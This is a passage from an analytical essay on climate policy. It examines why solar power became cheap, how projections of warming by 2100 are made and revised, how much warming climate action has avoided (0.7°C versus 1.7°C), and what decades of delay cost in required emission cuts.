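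The by-product story is mostly right up to the late 1990s. Nobody developed the first solar cells because of the climate, and the oil crises prompted much of the funding for early research. Chance also helped, because solar panels happen to be small, identical and suited to mass production, so engineers could try thousands of improvements in the time it takes to build one nuclear power station. Governments also supported nuclear power and carbon capture, partly for the climate, but neither has fallen in cost nearly as much.

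The delayed-return story fits the period since 2000 better. German politicians expected solar power to get cheaper, so their law lowered the tariff for new panels every year. Japan's 1994 subsidy also declined on a schedule. Module costs had fallen about sevenfold between 1980 and 2001. From 2001 to 2025, prices fell roughly fortyfold, in a market that Germany and its imitators had created. Judging by the order of events, I think it was luck that a promising technology existed, but climate policy created buyers when the technology most needed them.

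The motive may now be changing back. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, said in November 2026 that environmental concerns used to be the policy priority behind renewables but that "today, it's mainly energy security" (quoted in WAM, *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies*, 2026). If he is right, the spread of solar power after the 2026 oil shock is partly a result of climate policy, which made the panels cheap, and partly a response to concerns about energy security.

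### Would earlier deployment have brought the fall forward?

If deployment makes panels cheap, buying many more of them in the 1980s would have made solar power cheap years earlier. On the learning curve, cost depends on how many panels factories have made, not on the date.

The early part of the curve would also have been affordable. By the end of 2001, factories had made slightly under 2 GW of panels in total. If costs fell to $4.08 a watt at a 20% learning rate, those panels cost about $10 billion to make. Germany alone later committed more than ten times as much to solar subsidies. By this logic, a few rich countries could have made twenty years of progress in five or ten, at a cost that was small relative to their budgets.

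A learning curve does not prove that making more panels lowers their cost. Falling costs could instead be raising production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, or the two trends could be unrelated. Suppose that laboratory research lowers the cost by 7% a year regardless of sales, while output happens to double every three years. After three years, the cost is 0.93^3, or about 80%, of what it was. A researcher who plots cost against output will find a learning rate of about 20%, even though production did nothing to lower the cost. In that case, buying panels earlier would have meant paying more for them without making later panels cheaper.

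The breakdown by Kavlak and colleagues, which doesn't rely on the correlation, suggests that earlier demand would have sped up only part of the fall in cost. Economies of scale depend on demand, so earlier buyers would have brought them forward. They would also have encouraged companies to do more research. But research was responsible for about 60% of the fall before 2001. Much of it was done in universities and government laboratories, and some of it needed time as well as money. Buyers of solar panels also could not have hurried the chip industry, which supplied most of the silicon until the mid-2000s.

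Nemet thinks solar power, which took six decades to become cheap, could have done so faster. He lists nine kinds of action that he believes would have sped it up, covering research, sharing knowledge and creating markets. His judgement is well informed, but no experiment can test it. Steady research funding after 1980 and a German-style tariff in 1990 would probably have made solar power cheap some years earlier, though a claim of twenty years would need much better evidence.

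This dispute is a problem for both readings. People who hold the partial-success reading credit deployment policy with making solar cheap, but the more that policy contributed, the more the world lost by starting it so late. Someone who holds the failure reading and says that cheap solar was just luck must accept that waiting did less harm if policy hardly mattered.

### Forecasts that missed

Nemet reports that solar prices in 2019 were already below what the most optimistic experts had expected for 2030. In an earlier case study, *Solar Photovoltaics*, he had himself written that the technology was still too expensive for wide use without substantial further improvement.

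Official forecasts of solar installation were also far too low for many years. The IEA's main outlook in 2010 projected that the world would have about 180 GW by 2024, but it reached that level by early 2015. Later editions started from a higher base but made much the same mistake, projecting that yearly installations would level off soon after publication. The IEA can be partly excused because its main scenario covered only policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments kept adding more. But it also underestimated how quickly costs would fall, as did most other modellers.

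Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, proposed a method based on past data instead. They fitted learning curves to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, and calculated a range of likely future costs for each. They backtested the method on more than 50 technologies, making forecasts from only the data available in a past year and comparing them with what happened next. They also compared three futures for the energy system and found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars over continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the climate benefits.

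This is a big improvement on forecasts that assumed progress was about to stop. But although backtesting shows that learning curves predict costs well, it doesn't show that increasing output causes costs to fall. The forecasts depend on how much is deployed, so if some of the past decline would have happened anyway, speeding up deployment will save less than Way and colleagues expect.

Critics also say that falling panel prices leave out much of the cost of running a country on sunshine and wind.

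Storage used to be the strongest of these objections, but it is now much weaker. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* reports IRENA's estimate that solar plants with enough batteries to supply power continuously cost $54 to $82 per MWh in 2025. That estimate is for very sunny regions, and batteries that store electricity from noon to midnight would help little in Germany in January. The evidence so far also weighs against the objection about materials. Battery metals became more expensive in 2025, but pack prices still fell, partly because manufacturers switched to a cheaper chemistry, according to pv magazine India (2025). A shortage did raise the price of silicon between 2005 and 2008, until producers built more capacity.

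Grids are the most serious problem. According to WAM, 3,000 GW of advanced-stage renewable and storage projects are waiting for a grid connection. That is 60% more than a year earlier and four times the wind and solar capacity connected in 2025. Power lines don't get much cheaper as more are built, and they need permission from the people who live along the route.

Recent forecasts, unlike earlier ones, have been too high. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to Argus' *Global renewable power capacity to double by 2030* (2025). It now expects the world to install 547 GW of solar in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). This would be the first fall in more than ten years. BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW as recently as August but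 has since lowered that to 556 GW.

Chinese solar installations dropped by 55% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae. The main cause is a policy change that replaced fixed tariffs with auctions and market prices. Very cheap panels were not enough to sustain the boom once their owners had to sell power at market prices at midday, when other solar plants are selling too.

### What cheap power does not do

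The IEA still expects strong growth after 2026. *Renewables 2026* forecasts almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, 57% more than in the previous six years, and Infobae reports that renewables' share of the world's electricity would rise from 33% in 2025 to between 43% and 45%. Even so, renewable capacity would not reach triple its 2022 level until 2032, two years later than governments' goal.

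Fossil fuel use can keep rising while clean power grows, as it did after 2010. Kommersant's *МЭА* reports the IEA's estimate that world demand for fossil fuels would have been 8% higher in 2025 if renewables had not grown since 2010. That is a substantial difference, roughly equal to India's entire energy use.

Existing coal plants can keep running even when new renewables are cheaper to build and run than new fossil fuel plants, partly because their owners compare different costs. In 2024, 91% of new large renewable projects produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant, according to IRENA (2025). That comparison helps an investor decide what to build next, but for the owner of an existing coal plant, the money spent on building it is gone whether it runs or not. The plant is worth running as long as the price of electricity covers its fuel and upkeep, and it can earn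 the most on windless evenings when solar panels produce nothing. Many governments also pay coal plants to stay available, or guarantee them sales through long contracts.

Cheap renewables can therefore stop a country from building new coal plants long before they lead it to close existing ones. Britain did close its coal plants, but because of other policies as well as subsidised wind power.

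## Warming projections: how much of the fall is real

Cheap renewables have changed forecasts for the end of the century, even in countries where they haven't yet caused a coal plant to close. Expected warming by 2100 has fallen, and the best estimate is that policy and technology have together lowered it by about 0.7°C. The most quoted evidence for the partial-success reading is a larger fall, from about 4°C to under 3°C, but people often take those two numbers from different kinds of calculation.

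### How analysts project warming under current policies

The figure of just under 3°C is a current-policy projection, meaning the warming expected by 2100 if governments keep the policies now in force and add no stronger ones. UNEP publishes one every year in its Emissions Gap Report. So does Climate Action Tracker, a research project whose partners include Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute. Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* describes how the project gets from a country's laws to a temperature:

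1. Analysts study the policies of the main emitters and estimate each country's emissions to around 2030. They assume that most of the other countries, which produce about a fifth of the world's emissions, carry on as usual.
2. They extend these estimates to 2100. For each of five world regions, they find where its emissions rank among the scenarios that other modellers have published, and keep that rank the same for the rest of the century.
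3. They add emissions from international shipping, aviation and deforestation, and divide the total into individual gases.
4. They run a simple climate model many times, varying how strongly the climate responds to the gases. The simple model imitates the large climate models but runs far faster.
5. They report the median, the temperature that half of the runs exceed.

The second step is the most questionable. It assumes that if a region's emissions in 2030 are higher than those in 60% of the published scenarios, they will stay higher than those in 60% until 2100. Current policies therefore determine only the first few years of the projection. The next seventy depend on the reasonable assumption that governments will keep making the same relative effort.

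UNEP works in a similar way but reports a different statistic. According to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, its 2025 figure of 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below. Climate Action Tracker's figure for that year, 2.6°C, is a median, which warming has only a 50% chance of staying below. A median is always lower than the 66% level from the same projection, so the two organisations disagreed less than their headline figures suggest.

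### Where "about 4°C" came from

One source of the 4°C figure is UNEP, which estimated that the policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to warming "just below 4C", according to Tandon and Keating. Newspapers round this up. Dawn, for example, reported that the planet had been on course for around 4°C. Climate Action Tracker's median for 2015 was lower, at 3.6°C. If UNEP also used its 66% convention for the older figure, that would explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

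The other source is RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 as the highest of four standard emissions paths for climate modellers. It is named for the extra heating it reaches by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre, which is a little over twice what Charney's group calculated for a doubling of CO2. In 2013, the IPCC estimated that RCP8.5 would lead to 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

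RCP8.5 was an extreme baseline scenario that assumed no climate policy. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the scenario's developers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of emissions among the baselines available at the time. But some research papers called it "business as usual", and many readers then took its 4.3°C of warming as the normal result of doing nothing.

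A writer who mentions 4°C could therefore mean the warming expected under 2015 policies or the warming in a worst case with no climate policy. The two figures are similar by coincidence, so they are easy to confuse.

### Ten years of revisions

The table shows the main projections of warming by 2100, in °C. Some countries make part of their pledges conditional on outside help, such as money from richer countries. The lower pledge figure in each pair includes the conditional parts.

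| Year of estimate | Climate Action Tracker, current policies | UNEP, current policies | UNEP, pledges | UNEP, pledges and net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.6 | just below 4 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 to 2.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the first column came early. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports that Climate Action Tracker's figure for 2026 matches those from 2021 to 2024. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that the world's combined effort has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

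The small movements since then mostly reflect changes in method and data. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) shows that the drop to 2.6°C in 2025 was from 2.69°C to 2.64°C before rounding. Most of that drop came from a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100, and little came from new policy. According to Climate Action Tracker, the rise back to 2.7°C in 2026 came mostly from updated historical data and refined projections. A rise of 0.01°C, from 2.64°C to 2.65°C, would have been enough to change the rounded figure.

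Projected warming has stayed flat partly because of two changes that Climate Action Tracker finds roughly cancel each other out. Emissions in recent years have been higher than the project expected in 2020, which raises projected warming. But renewables are spreading so fast that its analysts now expect emissions to fall more quickly after they peak, which lowers it. That faster decline is less certain than the higher emissions, which have already happened.

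UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, but *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that fall to updated methods and warns that US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

That warning proved right for the pledges. In 2026, projected warming if countries keep their pledges rose by 0.2 to 0.3°C. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, said the outlook had worsened because the United States had formally left the agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards. The gap between what countries have promised and what their policies would deliver narrowed in 2026, but Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American promise after the withdrawal.

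UNEP's 2026 report uses Climate Action Tracker's data from the year before, so the two organisations' projections are not fully independent. Their agreement on warming of a little under 3°C is weaker confirmation than it looks.

It is harder to tell how much of the ten-year fall comes from changes in method. In October 2022, Climate Action Tracker changed how it extends emissions to 2100, and it cautions that its estimates "cannot solely be attributed to target improvements or real-world action". Each correction that the two organisations have quantified is 0.1°C or less. Several corrections could add up, but probably not to the 0.9°C fall in the projection since 2015, so most of that fall probably reflects changes in the world.

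### The new scenarios

In April 2026, a group led by Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University published the design of seven new emissions scenarios. Climate-modelling centres will use them for CMIP7, the shared set of experiments that will inform the next IPCC assessment. The final emissions data came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the scenarios through a simple climate model called FaIR, using 841 settings for how the climate and the carbon cycle respond. The table gives five of the seven, with the highest scenario of the previous generation for comparison.

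| Scenario | What it assumes | CO2 emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming by 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario | No climate policy, heavy use of coal | about 7,600 | 4.6 (3.5 to 6.2) |
| High | Governments roll back present policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Medium-low | As medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7 to 3.3) |
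| Low | Governments strengthen policy quickly | 673 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Very low | As close to 1.5°C as still seems plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.5) |

The rule that warming follows cumulative CO2 gives nearly the same answers without a computer. The planet has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so:

warming in 2100 ≈ 1.4 + 0.45 × future CO2 (in thousands of billions of tonnes)

This gives 2.7°C for the medium scenario, 3.1°C for the high one and 4.8°C for SSP5-8.5. Each is within about 0.2°C of the model's result, and other gases and air pollution can account for the difference. The top of the range has come down mainly because the new high scenario contains half as much CO2 as the old one.

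The top scenarios in the previous three generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C, so this is a real break. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* sets out three reasons given by Van Vuuren's group: recent emissions have followed a middling path, renewables have become cheap much faster than expected, and governments have adopted some, though still limited, climate policy.

The bottom of the range, meanwhile, has risen. Even in the very low scenario, warming now peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century before declining.

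The medium scenario in the set is a benchmark for judging stronger or weaker policy, and its designers say it should not be treated as the most likely future. The set no longer includes a baseline without climate policy. That makes sense for planning, because such a world no longer exists, but anyone estimating how much the response has achieved must take the counterfactual from older scenarios.

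### 0.7°C or 1.7°C

In May 2026, Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, made the most useful attempt to estimate the achievement. They worked from the provisional version of the medium scenario, which reached 2.8°C in 2100. The calculation itself is a subtraction:

gain = warming expected without the response − warming expected under current policies

The difficulty is in estimating how much the world would warm without a response. Hausfather and colleagues looked at the full range of baseline scenarios that the IPCC collected for its 2022 report. The average of these leads to about 3.5°C of warming, which makes the gain from the response about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline would make the gain about 1.7°C, because it leads to that much more warming than the medium scenario. They reject this choice because RCP8.5 was at the high end of the baselines and others were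 just as plausible.

The table repeats the subtraction with the final medium scenario of September, which reaches 2.9°C.

| Starting point | Warming by 2100, °C | Gain against 2.8°C | Gain against 2.9°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Average of the baseline scenarios | about 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Lowest baseline scenarios | close to the medium scenario | about 0 | about 0 |

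The last row is there because the lowest baselines had emissions about as low as RCP4.5, a middle path from 2011, and the new medium scenario is much like RCP4.5's successor. If one of those baselines was the true counterfactual, the response has achieved almost nothing. Few people would defend that view, but the scenarios alone can't rule it out. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which baseline the world was on, or whether it was on any of them.

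In September, Hausfather still put the gain at about 0.7°C out of 1.7°C, which is too close to 0.6°C for the difference to matter. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calculates that the medium scenario's fossil CO2 emissions to 2100 dropped by 570 billion tonnes between the provisional and final versions. That should have lowered the warming by about a quarter of a degree. The central estimate instead rose by 0.1°C, so changes in other gases, air pollution or the climate model's settings must have outweighed the lower emissions. Because the estimate can shift this much, it is accurate to a few tenths of a degree at best.

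The 0.7°C figure may be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC's collection dates from 2022, though modellers had run many of its scenarios several years earlier. Some of the baselines therefore already include cheaper solar and wind power. A baseline drawn up in 2011 would probably have been hotter, making the gain since then larger. Climate Action Tracker's 2015 figure suggests the same thing, because its 3.6°C under that year's policies is slightly hotter than the average baseline with no policy. Either the two calculations differ in method or the baselines already include some of the progress.

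The baselines, however, may have included too much coal. China's coal use grew extremely fast in the 2000s, and in 2019 Hausfather and a co-author wrote that this growth was not necessarily typical of the long run. If scenario builders extrapolated a boom that was bound to end, some of the 0.7°C fall corrects that mistake.

### Whether the high scenarios were ever plausible

The retirement of RCP8.5 caused a political row. In May 2026, Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios, and that a scenario is a description of what would follow from certain assumptions, not a prediction that they will come true.

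The serious version of the criticism comes from researchers such as Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has objected to RCP8.5 for years. RCP8.5 assumed that the world would burn five times as much coal by 2100. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that this was exceptionally unlikely, and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. The critics argue, roughly, that if that future was never going to happen, avoiding it is no achievement, and people who call it progress are taking credit for scientists having stopped using a bad scenario.

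Pielke adds that tens of thousands of studies relied on the retired scenarios and now need careful reconsideration. This is fair, because a study that used RCP8.5 to show what will happen without climate action probably overstated the damage, even if its physics was sound. He also argues that the world's expected path is now below RCP4.5, a scenario researchers had often presented as the result of strong climate policy. This goes too far, because by his own figures the range between the medium-low and medium scenarios is about 4.1 to 5.7 watts per square metre, which includes RCP4.5.

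Hausfather and colleagues accept that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, and that a tripling of global CO2 emissions by 2100 may not have been plausible even in 2011. But they think a doubling was quite possible. When RCP8.5 came out, emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly half, while clean energy was still expensive. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s before falling below it.

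Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, who worked with him on the new set of scenarios, told them that it was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Both can be right, since an outcome at the 90th percentile is unlikely but possible, and making it implausible still reduces the risk.

The critics have a good case against the 1.7°C figure. On Hausfather and colleagues' figures, about 1.0°C of it is the difference between an extreme baseline and an average one, not progress. Anyone who attributes the whole drop from RCP8.5 to climate action overstates its effect by more than a factor of two. The criticism is much weaker against the 0.7°C figure, which doesn't rely on RCP8.5.

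### How much of the credit belongs to Paris

UNEP calls the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering the projections. Climate Action Tracker goes further, saying its analysis "shows the Paris Agreement works" and citing the fall in its current-policy projection from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2025.

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so the drop reflects everything that changed in those ten years. The treaty prompted some new policies, but governments adopted others for different reasons. Solar panels and batteries also got cheaper, China's building boom slowed, and the project's methods changed.

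The timing fits the claim fairly well, since the projections improved most in the five years after the Paris conference. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. However, growth had been slowing before the treaty could have had much effect, and solar power first became competitive in much of the world in the years after Paris. Hausfather and colleagues think cheaper technology would probably have lowered the projections even without the agreement. Government subsidies had helped make that technology cheap, but Germany's solar law came fifteen years before Paris.

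The treaty's own process, in which governments submit new pledges every five years, has done little lately to lower projected warming. Climate Action Tracker found that the pledges for 2035 left its projection unchanged at 2.6°C. Most governments missed the deadline for submitting them.

UNEP estimates that the American reversal has raised projected world emissions by 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, and may add 0.1 to 0.2°C to warming, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). So one change of government could undo about 15 to 30% of the 0.7°C, and nothing in the treaty could prevent it.

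This does not show that Paris failed, because its regular pledges and reviews may have led governments to pass laws they would otherwise have delayed. Climate Action Tracker argues that several national reforms would probably not have happened without this process, which seems likely for at least some countries. But no one has separated the treaty's effect from other causes, and it almost certainly accounts for less than the full 1°C.

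### What the median leaves out

A single figure such as 2.8°C leaves out the wide range of possible outcomes. In the May analysis, the 5th to 95th percentile range for the provisional medium scenario was 2.1 to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. For the final version, the range is 2.2 to 3.9°C, with about a 3% chance of 4°C or more. Both ranges cover only how the climate might respond to a fixed path of emissions. They don't include uncertainty about what governments will do, and nobody has assigned probabilities to that.

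The estimated gain is meaningful even though the range is more than twice as wide. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, the average baseline would also have been hotter, and the same cut in emissions would have prevented more warming. The range matters more for how safe the outcome is. Even if governments keep to their present policies, there is a more than 5% chance that warming in 2100 will exceed the 3.5°C that scientists would have expected with no climate policy.

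Thawing permafrost, wetlands and wildfires could push the odds in that direction, because they release more greenhouse gas as the planet warms. Ben Poulter, co-author of a study on these emissions published in September 2026, said in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* that continued warming "threatens to feed further warming." The CMIP7 experiments should give a better idea of how large these effects are. In earlier rounds, every model received the same CO2 concentrations. This time, the models that can do so will calculate concentrations from emissions, so differences between models in how much carbon the land and oceans absorb will affect their projected temperatures.

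Damage also depends on more than temperature. In its 2022 report on climate impacts, the IPCC rated the risks at any given level of warming higher than it had in earlier reports. Hausfather and colleagues conclude that some of the harm older studies projected under RCP8.5 could still occur at lower temperatures.

Ending the projections at 2100 makes the record look better than it is. In the medium scenario, the world is still emitting 34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, so warming continues. Hausfather expects it to pass 3°C around 2110, with a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. In the May analysis, the provisional medium scenario reached about 3.7°C by 2150. It would have passed 3.5°C, the average baseline's level in 2100, around 2140. So unless emissions eventually reach net zero, the response has so far delayed warming by roughly forty years. That delay would still be very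 valuable, since it gives people time to adapt and to develop cheaper ways of cutting the remaining emissions.

### Why a projection is not a result

None of the 0.7°C of avoided warming has happened yet. The fall in projected warming depends mostly on emissions that people have not yet avoided, in decades after today's ministers have died. The estimate that solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025 also depends on a counterfactual, but the panels and turbines have already produced the electricity.

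Temperatures will be a poor test of the projection for the next twenty years or so, because warming will be similar whether the world keeps its climate policies or abandons them. Warming passes 2°C around 2050 in the medium scenario and in the 2040s in the high one. Emissions will be an earlier sign. In the medium scenario, total CO2 emissions must fall by about a fifth from their present level by 2100, and that decline hasn't clearly begun.

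The projections could also be too high. Forecasters underestimated solar power for years. They also overestimated the growth of fossil fuels, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Governments have tended to strengthen their policies over the past two decades, but current-policy projections assume no further strengthening.

It also leaves out further weakening. In the new high scenario, governments repeal their climate policies and clean technology advances more slowly. That leads to 3.3°C of warming, only 0.2°C below the average of the old baselines, so most of the fall in projected warming could still be reversed.

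## Models of delay: what the lost decades cost

The warming projections compare the present course with a world that never responded, but people who call the response a failure usually compare it with a world that responded much sooner. Measured against that earlier response, delay has more than tripled the pace of emissions cuts needed to stay below 2°C and has put 1.5°C out of reach, though it has added less to the warming so far than most people would guess.

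### The arithmetic of a carbon budget

Warming follows cumulative CO2 emissions, so every temperature limit has a carbon budget. Waiting makes the task harder because the budget shrinks while the emissions to be eliminated grow.

If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, they add up to a finite total, even over an unlimited time:

total future emissions = emissions in the first year ÷ yearly cut

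Emissions that start at 40 billion tonnes a year and fall by 4% a year add up to 1,000 billion tonnes in all. Dividing first-year emissions by a budget gives the percentage cut needed each year to stay within it.

At 2025 emissions, the Global Carbon Project's remaining carbon budgets would last 4 years for 1.5°C, 12 years for 1.7°C and 25 years for 2°C, according to *Studie* (2025). Each budget gives an even chance of staying below its limit. At about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the budgets come to roughly 170, 510 and 1,050 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

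If cuts had started earlier, the budget would also have included all the CO2 emitted since. The rounded fossil fuel data, plus an assumed 5 billion tonnes a year from land use, give about 1,290 billion tonnes for 1990 to 2025 and 840 billion for 2005 to 2025. First-year emissions were about 28 billion tonnes in 1990 and 34.5 billion in 2005. For 2°C and a 1990 start, the budget was therefore 1,050 + 1,290 = 2,340 billion tonnes, and the cut was 28 ÷ 2,340, or 1.2% a year. The table repeats this calculation for the other cases, with emissions of other gases assumed to be the same in each.

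| Limit | Yearly cut from 1990 | Yearly cut from 2005 | Yearly cut from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 1.9% | 3.4% | 25% |
| 1.7°C | 1.6% | 2.6% | 8% |
| 2°C | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4% |

Britain has cut its own emissions by about 2.3% a year since 1990. If the whole world had done the same, it would probably have stayed below 1.5°C. The 25% annual cut now listed for 1.5°C is more than four times the 5.7% fall in fossil emissions during the pandemic, and the world would have to repeat it every year. The 4% annual cut in the 2°C row looks more achievable, because it is only a little faster than Britain's pace over the past decade.

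The 1.5°C figure for 2026 depends heavily on the carbon budget used. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports a UNEP estimate of 130 billion tonnes from 2026, which would raise the required annual cut to about a third. A difference of 40 billion tonnes hardly changes the 2°C figure.

Delay matters this much because most fossil CO2 is recent. People have released about 70% of it since 1979 and nearly 60% since 1990, based on totals from Stoddard and colleagues and yearly data since then. Including CO2 from land clearing lowers these shares to a little under 60% and a little under half, because clearing made up more of the total in earlier centuries.

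### An alternative history in an economic model

A constant percentage cut is easy to calculate but not necessarily the cheapest path. In *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, Sanderson and O’Neill (2020) looked for the cheapest path from different starting years. They used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. It treats the world as a single economy in which one planner chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions, to make people as well off as possible between 1970 and 2150. Benefits in the distant future count for less, which economists call discounting.

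Sanderson and O'Neill allowed no emissions cuts until a chosen year, then let the model's planner begin them. They ran the model with 1,000 combinations of settings for how strongly the climate responds, how much clean technology costs and how heavily to discount the future. In the first set of runs, the planner had to keep warming below 1.5°C or 2°C as cheaply as possible.

| | Start in 1980 | Start in 2020 |
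|---|---|---|
| 2°C: change in emissions | +6% a decade to 2020 | −30% a decade to 2040 |
| 2°C: time until cuts cost 3% of world output a year | 50 years | 5 years |
| 2°C: highest yearly cost, share of world output | 13% | 16% |
| 1.5°C: change in emissions | −5% a decade to 2015 | −70% a decade to 2040 |
| 1.5°C: highest yearly cost, share of world output | 18% | 25% |

The exact cost figures are not very reliable. For a 2020 start, the paper's abstract gives peaks of 18% and 35%, but its main text gives 16% and 25%, with a range of 4% to 21% around the 16% figure.

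In the first row, which starts in 1980, the model's cheapest way to stay below 2°C let global emissions keep growing for forty years, but more slowly. Emissions in 2020 would have been about a quarter higher than in 1980, whereas fossil CO2 actually nearly doubled. Starting in 2025, about where the world is now, means cutting emissions by 45% a decade for 2°C and by 105% a decade for 1.5°C. A 105% cut means that, within ten years, people would have to remove more CO2 than they emit.

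Forty years of delay raised the total cost of limiting warming to 2°C much less than it raised the required speed of emissions cuts. Sanderson and O'Neill put the cost increase at about 20% in one place and "10% or so" in another. The increase is limited because waiting avoids early spending, and discounting reduces the present value of the larger costs that come later. For 1.5°C, the total cost roughly doubled.

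Each further year of delay adds about $0.5 trillion to the discounted cost of meeting the 2°C limit, and about $5 trillion for 1.5°C. Sanderson and O'Neill note that *The regrets of procrastination in climate policy* (Keller and colleagues, 2007) also found a cost of around $0.5 trillion a year for 2°C, measured from 2005. The match is mildly reassuring, though both studies rely on simple models of the world economy.

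In the second set of runs, the planner had no temperature limit and weighed the cost of cuts against the damage from warming. These results fit the failure reading much less well. Even with a planner that was perfect by the model's standards, only 18% of the runs that started in 1980 stayed below 2°C, compared with 5% of those that started in 2020. The typical temperature path barely depended on the starting year, and forty years of delay raised the damage in 2100 by about 15%.

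The model probably underestimates the cost of waiting. In it, the price of clean technology falls on a fixed schedule, to 36% of its 1970 level by 2010, whether or not anyone buys it. The planner knows the schedule in advance and so waits for lower prices. But purchases caused much of the fall in solar prices after 2001, so the model leaves out one of the main benefits of starting early.

DICE could also overstate the cost of meeting a temperature limit. Sanderson and O'Neill warn that it may require too much carbon removal to hold temperatures steady. They also accept that nobody in 1980 knew the world would later want to meet the Paris targets. Because the model has a single planner and no legislature, it can estimate the cost of waiting under its assumptions, but it can't show whether real governments were able to start sooner.

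### How the world lost the 1.5°C option

In October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world could no longer hold warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, which means passing the limit by no more than about 0.1°C before coming back down. A month earlier, according to Anderson, UNEP had identified a single path within the remaining carbon budget, on which CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. If emissions fell in a straight line from 43 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years, they would total about 130 billion tonnes.

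Limiting warming to 1.5°C was still possible in theory in 2015. At a constant yearly rate starting in 2016, emissions would have had to fall about 7% a year, which was extremely hard but much less unrealistic than 25%. The world therefore lost its last chance at 1.5°C in the same decade that solar power became cheap and warming projections fell.

On UNEP's lowest remaining path, warming still peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C. Mail & Guardian reports a 66% chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50% chance of getting back to 1.5°C by 2100. The path requires greenhouse gas emissions to be 45% below the 2025 level by 2035, and coal power at least 75% lower. Countries' pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15% by 2035. Each additional five years at current emissions adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

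Bringing the temperature back down is at least as hard. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. By the rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would cool the planet by about 0.14°C, less than the 0.2 to 0.3°C between the peak and 1.5°C. The two figures do not match exactly because methane cuts presumably provide some of the remaining cooling and UNEP gives different odds for the peak and for the return.

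People can remove CO2 by planting forests or with newer methods, such as burying charcoal made from plants. The geographer Julia Pongratz, quoted in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), says that a full year of removal by the newer methods offsets about 30 minutes of fossil emissions. That is roughly 2 million tonnes. Removing 320 billion tonnes over eighty years would require 4 billion tonnes a year, more than a thousand times what these methods remove now. Forests already remove far more than the newer methods, but they can burn. The research institute IIASA says that removal can credibly help bring warming back below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C. Anderson reports UNEP's estimate that, even on optimistic assumptions, it could take 50 years to reverse one decade of warming at the current rate.

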